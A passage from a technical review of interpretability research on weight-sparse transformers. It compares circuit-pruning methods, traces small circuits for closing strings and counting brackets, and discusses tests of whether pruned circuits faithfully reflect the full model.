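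Gao and colleagues found that longer pretraining lowered the language model's loss but generally made the pruned circuits larger.

Learned masks gave much smaller circuits at every target loss than ranking the nodes once by gradient attribution and keeping the top ones. A likely reason is that the single ranking scores each node in the intact model, while mask training recomputes the scores at every step for the current circuit. If two nodes do the same job, the ranking may include both. Mask training can drop one and keep the other, whose recomputed score reflects that it has become essential. Gao and colleagues also tried a smoother approximation to the step function, but it did not improve on their method.

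Finally, they reversed the test by ablating the circuit and keeping the rest of the model. The task loss became far worse, even though the circuit contains a tiny fraction of the nodes, and it worsened slightly more when they removed larger circuits. So the model needs these nodes. The result is weaker evidence that the circuit is complete or that its nodes do what they seem to do, since removing any bottleneck near the output would also cripple the model.

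### The same kind of masks in a vision model

*Sparse but not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) used nearly the same pruning method on an image classifier and did not find smaller sets of nodes in sparse models.

The model is DeiT-III B/16, a vision transformer with 12 blocks that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Zhang pruned the finished model rather than training a sparse one from scratch, using a method called Wanda to set 70 or 90 per cent of the weights to zero. Wanda removes the weights with the smallest product of weight size and typical input size. Zhang then retrained the pruned models for two passes through the training images, which recovered some of the lost accuracy. The dense model's accuracy was 83.7 per cent. After retraining on the labels, accuracy was 80.4 per cent at 70 per cent sparsity and 61.5 per cent at 90 per cent sparsity.

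The masks sit at the same eight locations in each block where Gao and colleagues define their nodes. However, a query, key or value node here is a whole head's vector, so a block has only 36 of them. Counting all eight locations, each block has 6,180 nodes and the model has 74,160. The objective is also nearly the same as theirs, but the penalty is a smooth version of the node count, λ Σ_i σ(τ_i), where σ is the sigmoid.

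Zhang pruned a separate circuit for each of 100 categories. Each circuit is trained to match the full model's decision about whether an image belongs to the category, because a circuit trained on the true labels can learn a rule that the model doesn't follow. Zhang then compared circuits at equal fidelity, measured by how often they agree with the full model beyond chance.

The dense model's circuits contained about 15 per cent of its nodes. The circuits of the four sparse models in the main comparison contained 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more. These differences are small, but their confidence intervals exclude zero. No variant of the procedure produced a reduction in circuit size that was clearly more than noise.

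Counting weights gives a different impression. The dense circuits contained 22.8 per cent of the dense model's weights, and the sparse circuits contained a share 1 to 2 percentage points higher of the weights that survived pruning. Since a 70-per-cent-sparse model has less than a third of the original weights, its circuits have about a third as many edges as the dense ones. An earlier version of the paper reported a similar reduction in edges, by a factor of 2.5, and a much larger increase in nodes, from 29 to 42 per cent. In both versions, the circuits have fewer edges mainly because the whole model has fewer weights.

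The comparison is sensitive to details of the pruning procedure. The table shows how much larger the circuits were in one 90-per-cent-sparse model than in the dense model, on a subset of 20 categories. Each difference is in percentage points, with circuit size measured as a percentage of the model's nodes.

| Detail | Standard choice | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the training images | shuffled: +1.46 | all images of the category first: +6.1 |
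| Value of a removed node | mean: +1.46 | its value on an image from another category: +0.18 |
| Normalisation | limited: +0.29 | free to rescale: −2.32 |

The last row concerns how normalisation can make circuits look better than they are. Because normalisation scales up whatever an ablation leaves, a few nodes can stand in for many. Zhang prevents this by never dividing by less than the full model's scale on the same image. In the forum replication, keeping the original scales also made circuits much larger at a given loss. Without Zhang's limit, the sparse circuits look smaller than the dense ones, though neither number in that row is clearly different from zero.

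Zhang's checks are also relevant to Gao and colleagues' search for the right k. Ranking nodes by their learned numbers works only within the trained circuit, because adding back nodes that training had switched off broke the circuit again. Retraining a circuit is more effective than trimming it. When Zhang doubled λ and retrained, the dense model's circuits needed 7.3 percentage points fewer nodes than circuits trimmed to the same fidelity, which is a good reason to tune λ separately for each model and task, as Gao and colleagues do. Two extractions with the same image order matched in circuit size but shared only about 65 per cent of their combined nodes, so the size is more reproducible than the list of nodes.

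The circuits do contain weights that matter for accuracy. Zhang pruned the dense model to 70 per cent sparsity without retraining, which reduced accuracy on the 100 categories to 70 per cent. Restoring only the pruned weights in a category's circuit, on average 3.6 per cent of the weights in the blocks, raised it to 84 per cent. In a stricter comparison with equal numbers of restored weights, restoring the circuit's weights undid 94 per cent of the damage, compared with 8 per cent for weights outside it.

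Several differences could explain why Zhang's sparse models did not concentrate the computation in fewer nodes. Zhang lists as a limitation that the models became sparse only after training. A finished dense model has already spread its concepts over many units, and brief retraining gives it little chance to rearrange them, whereas the models of Gao and colleagues become sparse gradually while they learn. Zhang's sparsest model also keeps one weight in ten, while the sparsest ones of Gao and colleagues keep one in a thousand. Zhang's models have no top-k function on their activations, and recognising a photograph depends much less on a simple rule than closing a bracket does. The study is therefore evidence against expecting simpler circuits from ordinary weight pruning, but only weak evidence against training sparse models from scratch.

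### Splitting dense weights into sparse factors

There may be a way to get sparse connections from a finished model without deleting so much of it. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ A B

The columns of A and the rows of B meet in a new set of intermediate units. For an input vector h, unit i computes

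z_i = h · A_i

where A_i is the ith column of A, and it adds z_i times the ith row of B to the output. Since most entries of A and B are zero, each unit reads from some of the inputs and writes to some of the outputs. The saving can be large if many weights share a pattern. If 100 inputs feed 100 outputs in the same proportions, W needs 10,000 weights for this, while a single intermediate unit needs 200.

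Yan and colleagues find the factors by minimising the average of ‖hW − hAB‖² over a small sample of real activations, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries. They hold one factor constant while solving for the other, then swap, and each time they zero out the entries that exceed the limit. A version that needs no data fits W itself. It stays closer to the original weights but harms the model's predictions more when there are few nonzero entries.

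To find a circuit, Yan and colleagues rank the intermediate units by attribution, keep the top k and set the rest to their means. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they take these means over the task's examples, so the circuit doesn't need to include units for information that is constant across the task. They check both that the kept units preserve the model's preference for the right answer and that ablating them reduces that preference.

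They first replaced a single MLP matrix in GPT-2 small and compared the result with a transcoder and with a method that decomposes weights into components. Before pruning, all the replacements had nearly the same language-modelling loss. On all four tasks, including picking the right name and following a year with a later one, the sparse factors reached the same scores with far fewer edges, and fitting them took less than 1 per cent of the data. They also needed fewer edges under zero ablation and in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. Exact factorisations with dense factors needed more edges, so the saving comes from the sparsity and not merely from adding intermediate units.

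Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small was harder, because the errors add up across layers. The loss was 3.90 at first and fell to 3.44 after Yan and colleagues fine-tuned the nonzero entries. A sparse model they pretrained with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but it used about 2.9 billion tokens, compared with about 21 million for the factorised model.

The two models' circuits were about equally good on two tasks. On the other two, ablating the circuit reduced the factorised model's performance, while it hardly reduced the pretrained model's performance or even improved it. But this is not a fair test of Gao and colleagues' design, because the pretrained model kept about a third of its weights, not one in a thousand, and Yan and colleagues had switched off its activation sparsity.

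Some of the units are interpretable. Of six high-ranking units in the circuit for comparing years, four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. But no top-k function limits how many units are active on a token, and each unit still has many edges. In one experiment, factorising the output matrices of GPT-2 small's 12 MLPs gave 9,208 intermediate units in total, or about 767 per matrix. If the factors of such a matrix contain half as many nonzero entries as the original, each unit has about 1,500 edges, compared with 3,840 in a dense factorisation.

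## Reading two circuits node by node

After pruning, an analyst still has to work out what each remaining node does. Gao and colleagues did this by hand for three of their 20 tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple. Each circuit took one researcher roughly a day, including the time spent deleting nodes that pruning had kept even though they hardly affected the loss, and checking each node's description by overwriting its activation.

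### Closing a string

In this task, the prompt is the start of a Python string, which the model must close with `")` or `')`. The tokeniser treats an opening bracket and the quotation mark after it as one token, `("` or `('`, so the two prompts in a pair differ only in that token. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The model has more layers than the usual eight, but the circuit uses only the MLP in layer 0 and one attention head in layer 10.

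1. **Embedding.** A double quotation mark puts a value into residual channel 207, and a single one puts a value into channel 205.
2. **MLP neurons.** Neuron 863 reads channel 207 and so responds to double quotation marks. Neuron 2790 reads channel 205 and responds to single ones.
3. **Residual writes.** Both neurons write to channels 985 and 460. Channel 985 is positive after either kind of mark, so it means "a quote is here". Channel 460 is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it means "which quote". (The paper's text calls these two channels neurons, but its diagram shows them as residual channels.)
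4. **Key and value.** In layer 10, head 82 turns channel 985 into a key and channel 460 into a value.
5. **Query.** At the last token, the head's query is a positive constant.
6. **Head output.** The head attends to the opening mark and writes its value to channel 83 at the last token. The sign of channel 83 then decides which closing mark the model predicts.

The published totals match this list. The MLP reads two channels and writes two, and the head reads two and writes one, for seven residual nodes. The two neurons and the head's query, key and value bring the total to 12 nodes. Two edges lead into the neurons and four lead out. The head has one edge into its key, one into its value and one out of its value, which brings the total to nine edges. The constant query needs no edge, and the count leaves out the embedding and the final matrix.

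With made-up round numbers, the first MLP produces a sum and a difference:

| | `("` | `('` | Any other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 863 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2790 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Channel 985 (sum) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Channel 460 (difference) | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose the query multiplies the key by 6. In a prompt of 20 tokens, the opening mark scores 6 and every other token scores 0, so the mark gets about 95 per cent of the attention. The head writes about 0.95 for a double mark and about −0.95 for a single one. In a prompt of 256 tokens, the mark's share of attention falls to about 61 per cent, but the output keeps its sign because all the other values are zero.

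The constant query is a simplification. Going by the loss figures given earlier, it removes about 18 per cent of the query's contribution on pretraining text.

The two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have 41 edges connecting them to the whole network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. In a dense model with 2,048 residual channels, the same parts would have 16,384 edges. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find this circuit by following the edges, without any prompts from the task.

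They also looked at the nodes on ordinary pretraining text, where some but not all had a single meaning. The head's output to channel 83 is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They picked this example because it is so clean. The nine edges explain only part of that pattern. With a constant query and keys that respond only to opening marks, the head would keep attending to the opening mark after the string had closed. Something outside the circuit presumably cancels the signal then.

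### Counting brackets

The second task is to close a Python list with one square bracket if it is flat and two if it is nested. It uses a different model, whose heads have attention sinks that let them write almost nothing when their attention scores are low. The model's algorithm has three steps, none of which uses the embedding of the last token.

1. **Detecting.** The embedding of an opening bracket writes to residual channels 759, 826 and 1711. In layer 2, value channel 12 of head 125 adds these up, so it is active at every opening bracket.
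2. **Averaging.** The query of head 125 is nearly zero and its keys are constant, so every token gets the same attention. The head averages the bracket detector over the context and writes the result to channel 1249, whose size stands for the depth of the list.
3. **Thresholding.** In layer 4, head 80 uses channel 1249 as its query. On a flat list the scores stay far below the sink and the head writes almost nothing. On a nested list they far exceed it, and the head writes a positive value to channel 1079, which makes the model predict two closing brackets.

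An average is a poor way to count brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. If the detector is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, one bracket among 10 tokens gives an average of 0.1, while one among 100 gives 0.01. Suppose head 80's score for every token is 80 times the average and its sink has a strength of 14.

| Context | Opening brackets | Channel 1249 | Score | Attention not lost to the sink | Closing brackets predicted |
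|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list, 10 tokens | 1 | 0.10 | 8 | 2% | one |
| Nested list, 10 tokens | 2 | 0.20 | 16 | 99% | two |
| Flat list, 100 tokens | 1 | 0.01 | 0.8 | under 0.1% | one |
| Nested list, 100 tokens | 2 | 0.02 | 1.6 | under 0.1% | one (wrong) |
| Flat list, 10 tokens including a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 0.20 | 16 | 99% | two (wrong) |

The long nested list has a lower average than the short flat one, so no fixed threshold classifies both correctly. The string circuit avoids this problem because it encodes its answer in the sign of a channel, which dilution does not change.

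### The failures the circuit predicted

Gao and colleagues got the model to give both kinds of wrong answer. When they put a code comment with an unmatched opening bracket before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets. When they lengthened nested lists, the unpruned model began to close them with one bracket. In their plots, as lists grow to about 70 elements, channel 1249 falls from roughly 0.27 to 0.1 and the probability of the right answer falls from around 0.8 to 0.2.

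These are good tests because pruning optimizes a circuit only for low loss on the task's own prompts, which would not make its mistakes on other prompts match the full model's. The forum post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* describes a head whose attention was uniform only because pruning had removed its queries and keys. But here the unpruned model fails on long lists, which suggests that head 125 really does average.

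The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar capability, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the weakness is not specific to weight-sparse models. It seems plausible that the dense models average too, but a shared mistake is weaker evidence of this than a traced circuit, since a dense model could fail on a long list for some other reason.

The diagram of this circuit has 7 nodes and shows only 4 of 1,500 edges, while the string circuit's diagram showed 9 of 41. The channels it describes have 283 edges to the rest of the model. The description also leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 MLP neurons in layer 7, which have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues say that it would be hard to make progress on this circuit without data from the task.

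### One channel with two writers

The omitted channels in layer 3 are in the circuit because layer 3 also writes to channel 1249. One of its heads does essentially the same computation as head 125, and another copies what layer 2 wrote. Because each layer's write is a separate node, the circuit shows both layers' contributions to the depth signal.

The two writes rise and fall together, both on the task and on pretraining text, so Gao and colleagues suspected that layer 3 only amplifies layer 2. To check, they replaced the layer 3 write with a linear function of the layer 2 write and measured the loss on pretraining text. The loss rose by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the layer 3 write to zero. They then removed layer 3 from the circuit and scaled up the layer 2 write to compensate. For example, if layer 2 writes 0.2 and layer 3 adds 0.3, multiplying the layer 2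 write by 2.5 gives the same total.

This rescaling makes the circuit easier to describe, but it loses what the separate nodes had shown. If layer 3 also used the channel for something unrelated to lists, rescaling would delete that second use without changing the task loss, because the task does not depend on it. Gao and colleagues also warn that rescaling is a powerful operation that can hide superposition, and the pruning algorithm itself cannot use it. Their linear test is the safeguard, and it accounts for about 82 per cent of the effect of the layer 3 write. Layer 2 does not predict the other 18 per cent. They regard this remainder as negligible by comparison, which is reasonable for a claim about counting brackets but less reassuring for the claim that the channel carries nothing else.

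They rescaled one other node, layer 4's write to channel 1079. In the pruned circuit, the neurons of layer 7 read this channel and strengthen its effect on the prediction, and removing that MLP raises the task loss. Scaling up channel 1079 makes the MLP unnecessary. On pretraining text, replacing the MLP's output with a linear approximation raised the loss by 0.000058 nats per token, compared with 0.000269 for zeroing it, so the MLP's effect is mostly linear there too. This rescaling is also less suspicious because it has the same effect as the scale and shift that pruning already fits to the logits.

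### What coarser nodes would leave out

If whole heads and MLPs were the only nodes, the string circuit would consist of the first MLP and head 82. An analyst could see from the attention pattern that the head attends to the opening mark. But the two facts the head combines, that there is a quote and which kind it is, would be inside a single node, as would the constant query.

Treating heads as whole units loses more detail in the bracket circuit. Head 125 has a flat attention pattern, so it could easily pass for a head that does nothing in particular. The prediction about long lists depends on knowing what its value channel detects, that the head averages this signal, and that the average goes into the query of head 80. Knowing only that both heads matter would not have led anyone to try a list of 70 elements.

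Circuits made only of MLP neurons, such as those of Arora and colleagues, would fail differently, by leaving out the steps that happen outside the MLPs. The string circuit would keep neurons 863 and 2790 but wouldn't explain how the information they detect reaches the last token. In the bracket circuit, none of the described steps takes place in an MLP. Pruning kept only 48 neurons there, all in layer 7, and Gao and colleagues removed them as redundant. A neuron circuit for this task might therefore consist mostly of the part that explains it least.

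The third circuit they read by hand also uses only attention, as far as they describe it. The model must track whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string, and they believe it does so in two steps. When the code creates the variable, a head in layer 4 copies the name onto the token that holds the type, either `set()` or an empty string. When the name appears again, a head in layer 6 uses it as both query and key to find that token, then copies the type to the end of the prompt. The seven channels involved have 100 edges to the rest of the network. The query in this circuit cannot be a constant because it has to match the name.

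### Reading single weights over all the training text

Each of these circuits explains one task, but a weight may have other functions elsewhere. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead take one nonzero weight at a time and try to describe when it matters on text like the model's training data.

1. It sets the weight to zero and records where in the text the model's predictions change most.
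2. It gives those passages, with eight tokens of context on either side, to a language model, which writes up to 100 short Python functions. Each function is a guess at the positions where the weight matters.
3. It scores each function by switching the weight off everywhere except where the function returns true, and then by doing the reverse.

A good function recovers nearly all the lost performance in the first run and almost none in the second. The score is the lower of two values, the share recovered in the first run and one minus the share recovered in the second. A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75 and picks no more than half of all positions. A function that picked positions at random could not score much above 0.5.

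One weight in layer 6 of a code model from Gao and colleagues is an ideal case. Its function is to check whether the current token is "import" or "from". Restoring the weight only at those tokens recovers all of the loss, while restoring it only at other tokens recovers none.

Because a function may fit only the text it came from, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested each one on new text. They sampled weights from the MLPs of four models: the code model, a sparse and a dense model from the forum replication, and Pythia-70M, a small dense model. The stricter test in the last column requires a reliably high average over ten separate pieces of new text.

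| Model | Interpretable on one new text | Interpretable over ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The ICML 2026 abstract of this work, titled *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones. These figures are for one new text. The stricter test cuts them by more than half in the code model, but it strengthens the comparison between sparse and dense models because the dense models lose almost everything. The choice of language model changes the percentages by up to about 30 points, but never the order of the four models.

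Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that the great majority of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation, but this is true only if the count includes zeros, which make up about 99 per cent of the code model and need no explanation. About 85 per cent of the nonzero weights fail the stricter test.

The method fits the string circuit well. The weight from channel 207 to neuron 863 scores 0.99, and the one from channel 205 to neuron 2790 scores 0.98. Neuron 863 has three other incoming weights, which the circuit does not use. Together, the four weights' descriptions cover double-quoted text, string assignments, dictionary entries and docstrings, so the neuron seems to respond to several kinds of evidence for a double quotation mark, only one of which is necessary for the task.

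Another weight from the circuit for closing strings lowers the probability of a closing mark while a string is still open. Its best score was −0.98 when the functions could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could look back eight tokens. The first score was low because the functions lacked context, and a quotation mark alone does not show whether it opens or closes a string.

Even the longer window would probably not be enough to capture nesting depth. None of the functions the language models wrote kept track of anything across a whole prompt, which is necessary for counting opening brackets over a hundred tokens. A weight that depends on depth could therefore fail the test even though its role is easy to describe. The percentages also cover only MLP weights, while the main steps of the bracket circuit all run through attention. A function that picks out the right positions explains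 when a weight matters, but not what it contributes there. For the weight from channel 207, that explanation still comes from the circuit.

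## Testing whether the circuit is the one the model uses

The bracket-counting circuit predicted mistakes that the whole model then made, a test that pruning does not select for. Other circuits may reach a low loss through computations that the whole model does not use.

### Circuits that the model does not use

A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program tested this directly in the forum replication mentioned earlier, which mostly confirmed that weight-sparse models have smaller circuits. The researcher used zero ablation to prune small models of the kind Gao and colleagues introduced, then compared the circuits with the whole models and found four kinds of mismatch.

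In the ordinary pronoun task, the model reads a clause such as "when Rita smiled," and predicts "she". A nonsense version of the task instead assigns "is" as the right answer after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model has no reason to predict either word there, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95 per cent for the assigned word. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

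The nonsense circuit is three times larger, which is somewhat reassuring. But 30 nodes is still very few, and pruning never changed a weight. The model presumably does detect the gender of a name, so the search only had to find some route from that signal to the two assigned words. There were many candidates, since a model with 20,000 nodes has more than 10^96 different sets of 30.

The second mismatch is a missing attention pattern. In the whole model, one head in the pronoun circuit attends strongly from the last token to the name. Pruning removed all of the head's queries and keys, so in the circuit it attends to every token equally. The circuit still works because the head's remaining value channels are strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere, so averaging them over all tokens preserves the name's gender. An analyst who read only the circuit would conclude that the model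 doesn't need to find the name.

Third, some nodes change their meaning:

- A node in the circuit for choosing "him" or "her" is negative on female names in the pruned model and positive on male names in the whole model.
- Another node in a circuit for the same task shows the gender of the first person at the last token, but only in the pruned model. In the whole model, its value there does not depend on the first name.
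- A node in the question-mark circuit separates questions from statements after pruning. In the whole model, its value on the last token does not predict whether the sentence was a question.

The first of these is fairly harmless because the node distinguishes the two genders either way. The other two are worse because an analyst would mislabel what the node does in the model.

Finally, the circuit and the full model can behave differently on new prompts. The prompts for the "him" or "her" task look like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and the right pronoun matches the first name. The researcher pruned only on prompts where the two people have different genders, so choosing the pronoun that matches the first name and choosing the one that doesn't match the second name both work.

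| First name | Second name | Right answer | Rule: match the first name | Rule: opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him | him |
| Mia | Leo | her | her | her |
| Leo | Peter | him | him | her |
| Mia | Rita | her | her | him |

The whole model gets 89 per cent of the mixed-gender prompts right and 81 per cent of the same-gender ones, so it must mostly follow the first rule. The researcher pruned it 100 times with different random starting masks and data orders, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. On same-gender prompts, many of these 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero, so they followed the second rule. Other runs with the same settings behaved quite differently.

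The problem is partly due to the prompts, which don't distinguish the two rules. But an analyst rarely knows in advance which rules a set of prompts fails to distinguish, and a single pruning run would not have revealed the problem.

### Zero ablation and free normalisation

Two choices in the procedure probably made these failures more likely. The first was to recompute normalisation in the pruned model. Suppose 50 nodes in the whole model each write 0.2 in favour of the right answer, and a circuit keeps only three of them.

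| | Total written for the right answer | Root mean square of the stream | Value after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 10 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Circuit, normalisation recomputed | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Circuit, original scale kept | 0.6 | 5 | 0.12 |

Zhang guarded against this effect in the image classifier, and here it makes three nodes seem to do what all 50 do. The researcher confirmed that the stream after the last layer was smaller in pruned models.

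Keeping the whole model's scales makes the circuits larger, and it did not solve the problem. The circuits generalised better to same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 residual channels but, to the researcher's surprise, worse in the model with 1,024. The 100 runs for each model shared one set of tuned settings, so either result may partly reflect how well those settings happened to suit the model.

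The other choice is zero ablation, which shrinks the residual stream because removed nodes write nothing to it. The researcher chose it because it gave smaller circuits, but later doubted the choice. This is a problem for the whole method, because researchers who choose between procedures by circuit size and loss will favour one that makes it easier for a circuit to score well without matching what the model does.

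It is unclear how far these results count against the circuits of Gao and colleagues, who used mean ablation and larger models. The replication did not repeat its four comparisons with mean ablation. The researcher concludes only that the pruning algorithm is flawed, not that weight-sparse training is. The remaining work is to find a good measure of faithfulness, change the algorithm to optimise it, and check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

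It is hard to check whether a circuit contains the nodes that matter most to the model. The researcher tried measuring the share of the 20 most important nodes, judged by ablating them one at a time, that appear in the circuit. Every circuit scored badly. But the missing nodes often had dense activations with no obvious meaning, and the researcher suspects that they mainly keep later activations in their normal range, much like a constant bias. A low score may therefore be weak evidence that the circuit misses the mechanism.

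Attribution graphs built from transcoders may be less prone to this kind of cheating because they aren't pruned directly for a low loss on the final prediction. The researcher expects them to be more faithful but would like someone to check. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives a reason to check, since the transcoders in its toy example matched the network's behaviour while skipping one of its steps.

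### Removing random subsets of nodes

A search that can remove any set of nodes can choose a set whose effects cancel in the way the task requires. A commenter on the replication, who works on splitting a model's weights into simple pieces, reported the same problem in that work and proposed removing random subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes instead of all of them at once.

Suppose three nodes affect the score for the right answer. K adds 1, A adds 5 and B subtracts 4. An analyst proposes that K alone is the circuit.

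| Nodes left running | Score for the right answer |
|---|---|
| K, A and B (the whole model) | 2 |
| K | 1 |
| K and A | 6 |
| K and B | −3 |

Removing A and B together leaves a positive score, so K passes the usual test. But A does matter, because removing only A lets B make the model prefer the wrong answer (last row). The usual test tries only one combination of removed nodes. With 20 nodes there are about a million possible combinations, and random subsets sample from all of them.

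The commenter says this method also removes the need to freeze the normalisation. This is presumably because many of the other nodes are still running at any time, so the residual stream keeps much of its size.

A stricter version of the test has an adversary choose the worst subset. The commenter's group switched from random to adversarial subsets in its own training. It makes the adversary choose one pattern for a whole batch of prompts, because an adversary that could pick a new subset for every prompt could exploit random noise and break even a faithful circuit.

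The toy example also shows why one might hesitate to use random ablation. A and B nearly cancel in the real model, so someone who wants a short description of its behaviour may be happy to leave both out. Random ablation treats both as part of the mechanism, so it will tend to give larger circuits. Nobody has yet shown whether weight-sparse models keep their advantage under random ablation.

### Causal scrubbing

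Gao and colleagues agree that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. They would like to meet the standard of causal scrubbing, a test that Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. Gao and colleagues describe the test as two conditions.

1. If the explanation treats two values of a node as meaning the same thing, exchanging one for the other must not affect performance.
2. If the explanation treats a node as irrelevant, any value that the node takes on the pretraining data must be an acceptable replacement.

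In the bracket-counting circuit, channel 1249 is labeled as the nesting depth of a list. In the earlier example with round numbers, the channel was 0.20 on a short nested list and 0.02 on a long one of the same depth. Putting 0.02 into the short list would make the model close it with one bracket instead of two. The label "depth" therefore fails the test, because it implies that the two values are interchangeable. The label "average number of opening brackets per token" would pass.

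The circuits of Gao and colleagues do not fully meet either condition. To test something close to the first, they gave every node in a circuit a low value ℓ and a high value r, and replaced its activation with whichever was closer. They introduced this replacement gradually during training so that ℓ and r could adjust.

Many of the circuits still did their task, though the results were noisy. Larger models tended to do better when the number of nonzero weights was held constant. Models with more nonzero weights also tended to do better, but their circuits were larger, so the models with the smallest circuits were not the ones whose nodes behaved most like simple switches.

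A node can fail this test and still be understandable. One node in the bracket task has a different level for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list. Two values cannot represent all three levels, but a person can easily describe them.

The second condition was much harder to satisfy with random values than with means. Gao and colleagues argue that using the mean is nonetheless "not so bad", and they answer three objections that Chan and colleagues raised.

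- Mean ablation can push the model into abnormal states. Besides the reply mentioned earlier, that such states should usually hurt performance, Gao and colleagues point out that this matters only if the circuit depends on the removed nodes.
- Its effect on the score can be unpredictable. They reply that this adds noise, which probably makes circuits look worse on average rather than better.
- It can remove variation that the model relies on. Here they rely on the reversed test described earlier, in which the model fails at the task without its circuit.

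The replication weakens the first reply because the circuit for the nonsense task looks like one of the rare abnormal states that help, though this was under zero ablation. The third reply doesn't rule out that the circuit is missing a part either. In the pronoun circuit, for example, removing the value channels that carry the name's gender would probably ruin the whole model's predictions, even though the circuit lacks the queries and keys that find the name.

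### What changes when the nodes change

Even a circuit that passes these tests is only one of several that an analyst could have reported. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, measured how much the conclusions depend on which circuit is reported. They used a task whose structure they knew in advance, predicting the next step of a short proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs.

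In a simple problem, the model has proofs of p and q and must prove "p and q" with the command that joins them. In a combined problem, it must prove "(p and q) or r" without a proof of r, so it has to choose the left side and then join p and q as before. The four simple tasks and five combined ones use random names and include an irrelevant extra premise.

The models have the same dimensions as the usual one of Gao and colleagues, but between none and 90 per cent of their weights are zero. Even the sparsest therefore keeps one weight in ten, far more than the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues. After ordinary training on proofs, Sheng and Fu trained the models further by reinforcement learning on combined problems only. They then extracted three kinds of graph:

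- The core circuit contains only attention output channels and MLP neurons. Learned masks choose the ones that preserve the exact answer.
- The extended support graph comes from the same kind of masks but also includes reads, queries, keys, values and writes.
- The fixed-loss pruning graph is the closest to the method of Gao and colleagues. It ranks the nodes by learned scores and keeps the smallest number tested that reaches a loss of 0.12.

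In the two larger graphs, Sheng and Fu also compared separate query and key nodes with merged ones, the change Gao and colleagues wished they had made.

That change mattered little. Sheng and Fu compared three groups of models, whose training before reinforcement learning had covered the full mix of problems, only simple ones or only combined ones. Merging the queries and keys changed the share of nodes in the graph by at most 2.4 percentage points on average in any group, and it never changed which of two groups had the larger graph. There was one exception in models without reinforcement learning. When queries and keys were merged, pruning graphs were larger in models with 25 per cent zero weights than in those with 90 per cent (20.7 against 18.5 per cent of all nodes), but they were about the same size when queries and keys were separate (17.3 and 17.4).

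Other choices mattered more. When Sheng and Fu tightened the target loss of the pruning graph from 0.08 to 0.04, the models trained on the full mix went from the second-largest graphs to the largest. The ranking also depends on the kind of graph. The models trained on the full mix have the smallest core circuits, but at a target loss of 0.12 those trained on combined problems have the smallest pruning graphs. Sheng and Fu do not compare the three kinds of graph because each has its own set of possible nodes, but a reader who saw only one kind could still easily draw a general conclusion about which training gives simpler circuits.

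### How ties can create a shared circuit

Sheng and Fu tested whether a dense model and a model with 75 per cent zero weights use the same attention heads. They listed the ten heads with the most connections in each model's graph and compared the lists by the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared items divided by the number of different items in the two lists together. Two lists of ten that share eight items have an index of 8/12, or 0.67.

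On problems that both models solved, the index was 0.666, but this is weak evidence of a shared circuit because it depended on how the program broke ties. Many heads had the same number of connections, and the program took tied heads in numerical order. For example, if heads 1 to 40 tied in both models, the program would pick heads 1 to 10 for both, while random choices would have two or three heads in common on average. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the index fell to 0.028, or about half a head in common.

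They also compared connections grouped by layer, by the type of component at each end and by their role in the simple tasks. The overlap index was 0.163, against 0.155 for a random baseline that favoured high-scoring groups. At the other levels of sparsity the overlap was above the baseline, for instance 0.326 against 0.186 at 50 per cent. As a separate check, they scored individual weights by a gradient method that produced no ties at the cut-off. The overlap between the top heads was then 0.0058, against 0.0053 for heads picked at random.

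| Conclusion | Choice that Sheng and Fu varied | Did it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Which training gives larger graphs | merged or separate queries and keys | yes, after reinforcement learning |
| Which training gives larger pruning graphs | target loss | no, the order changes between 0.04 and 0.08 |
| Which training gives the smallest graph | core circuit or pruning graph | no |
| Dense and sparse models share their main heads | order in which tied heads are picked | no, 0.666 falls to 0.028 |
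| Dense and sparse models share groups of connections | comparison with a random baseline | not at 75 per cent zero weights |

Low overlap can show that a claim of shared heads is unfounded, but it does not prove that the two models work differently. Renumbering the heads in a layer does not change what the model computes, so head 5 in one model need not correspond to head 5 in another.

Sheng and Fu support one finding with an intervention. For each combined problem, they looked for "bridge" nodes, which are in its core circuit but not in the circuits for the simple problems that make it up. In the model with 75 per cent zero weights, ablating all of these nodes reduced accuracy on every combined task, from 97.5–100 per cent to 29.5–94 per cent, while accuracy on the matching simple tasks stayed at 99.5 per cent or more. So these nodes seem to help combine the steps rather than carry them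 out. In the dense model, ablating bridge nodes had no effect on some combined tasks.

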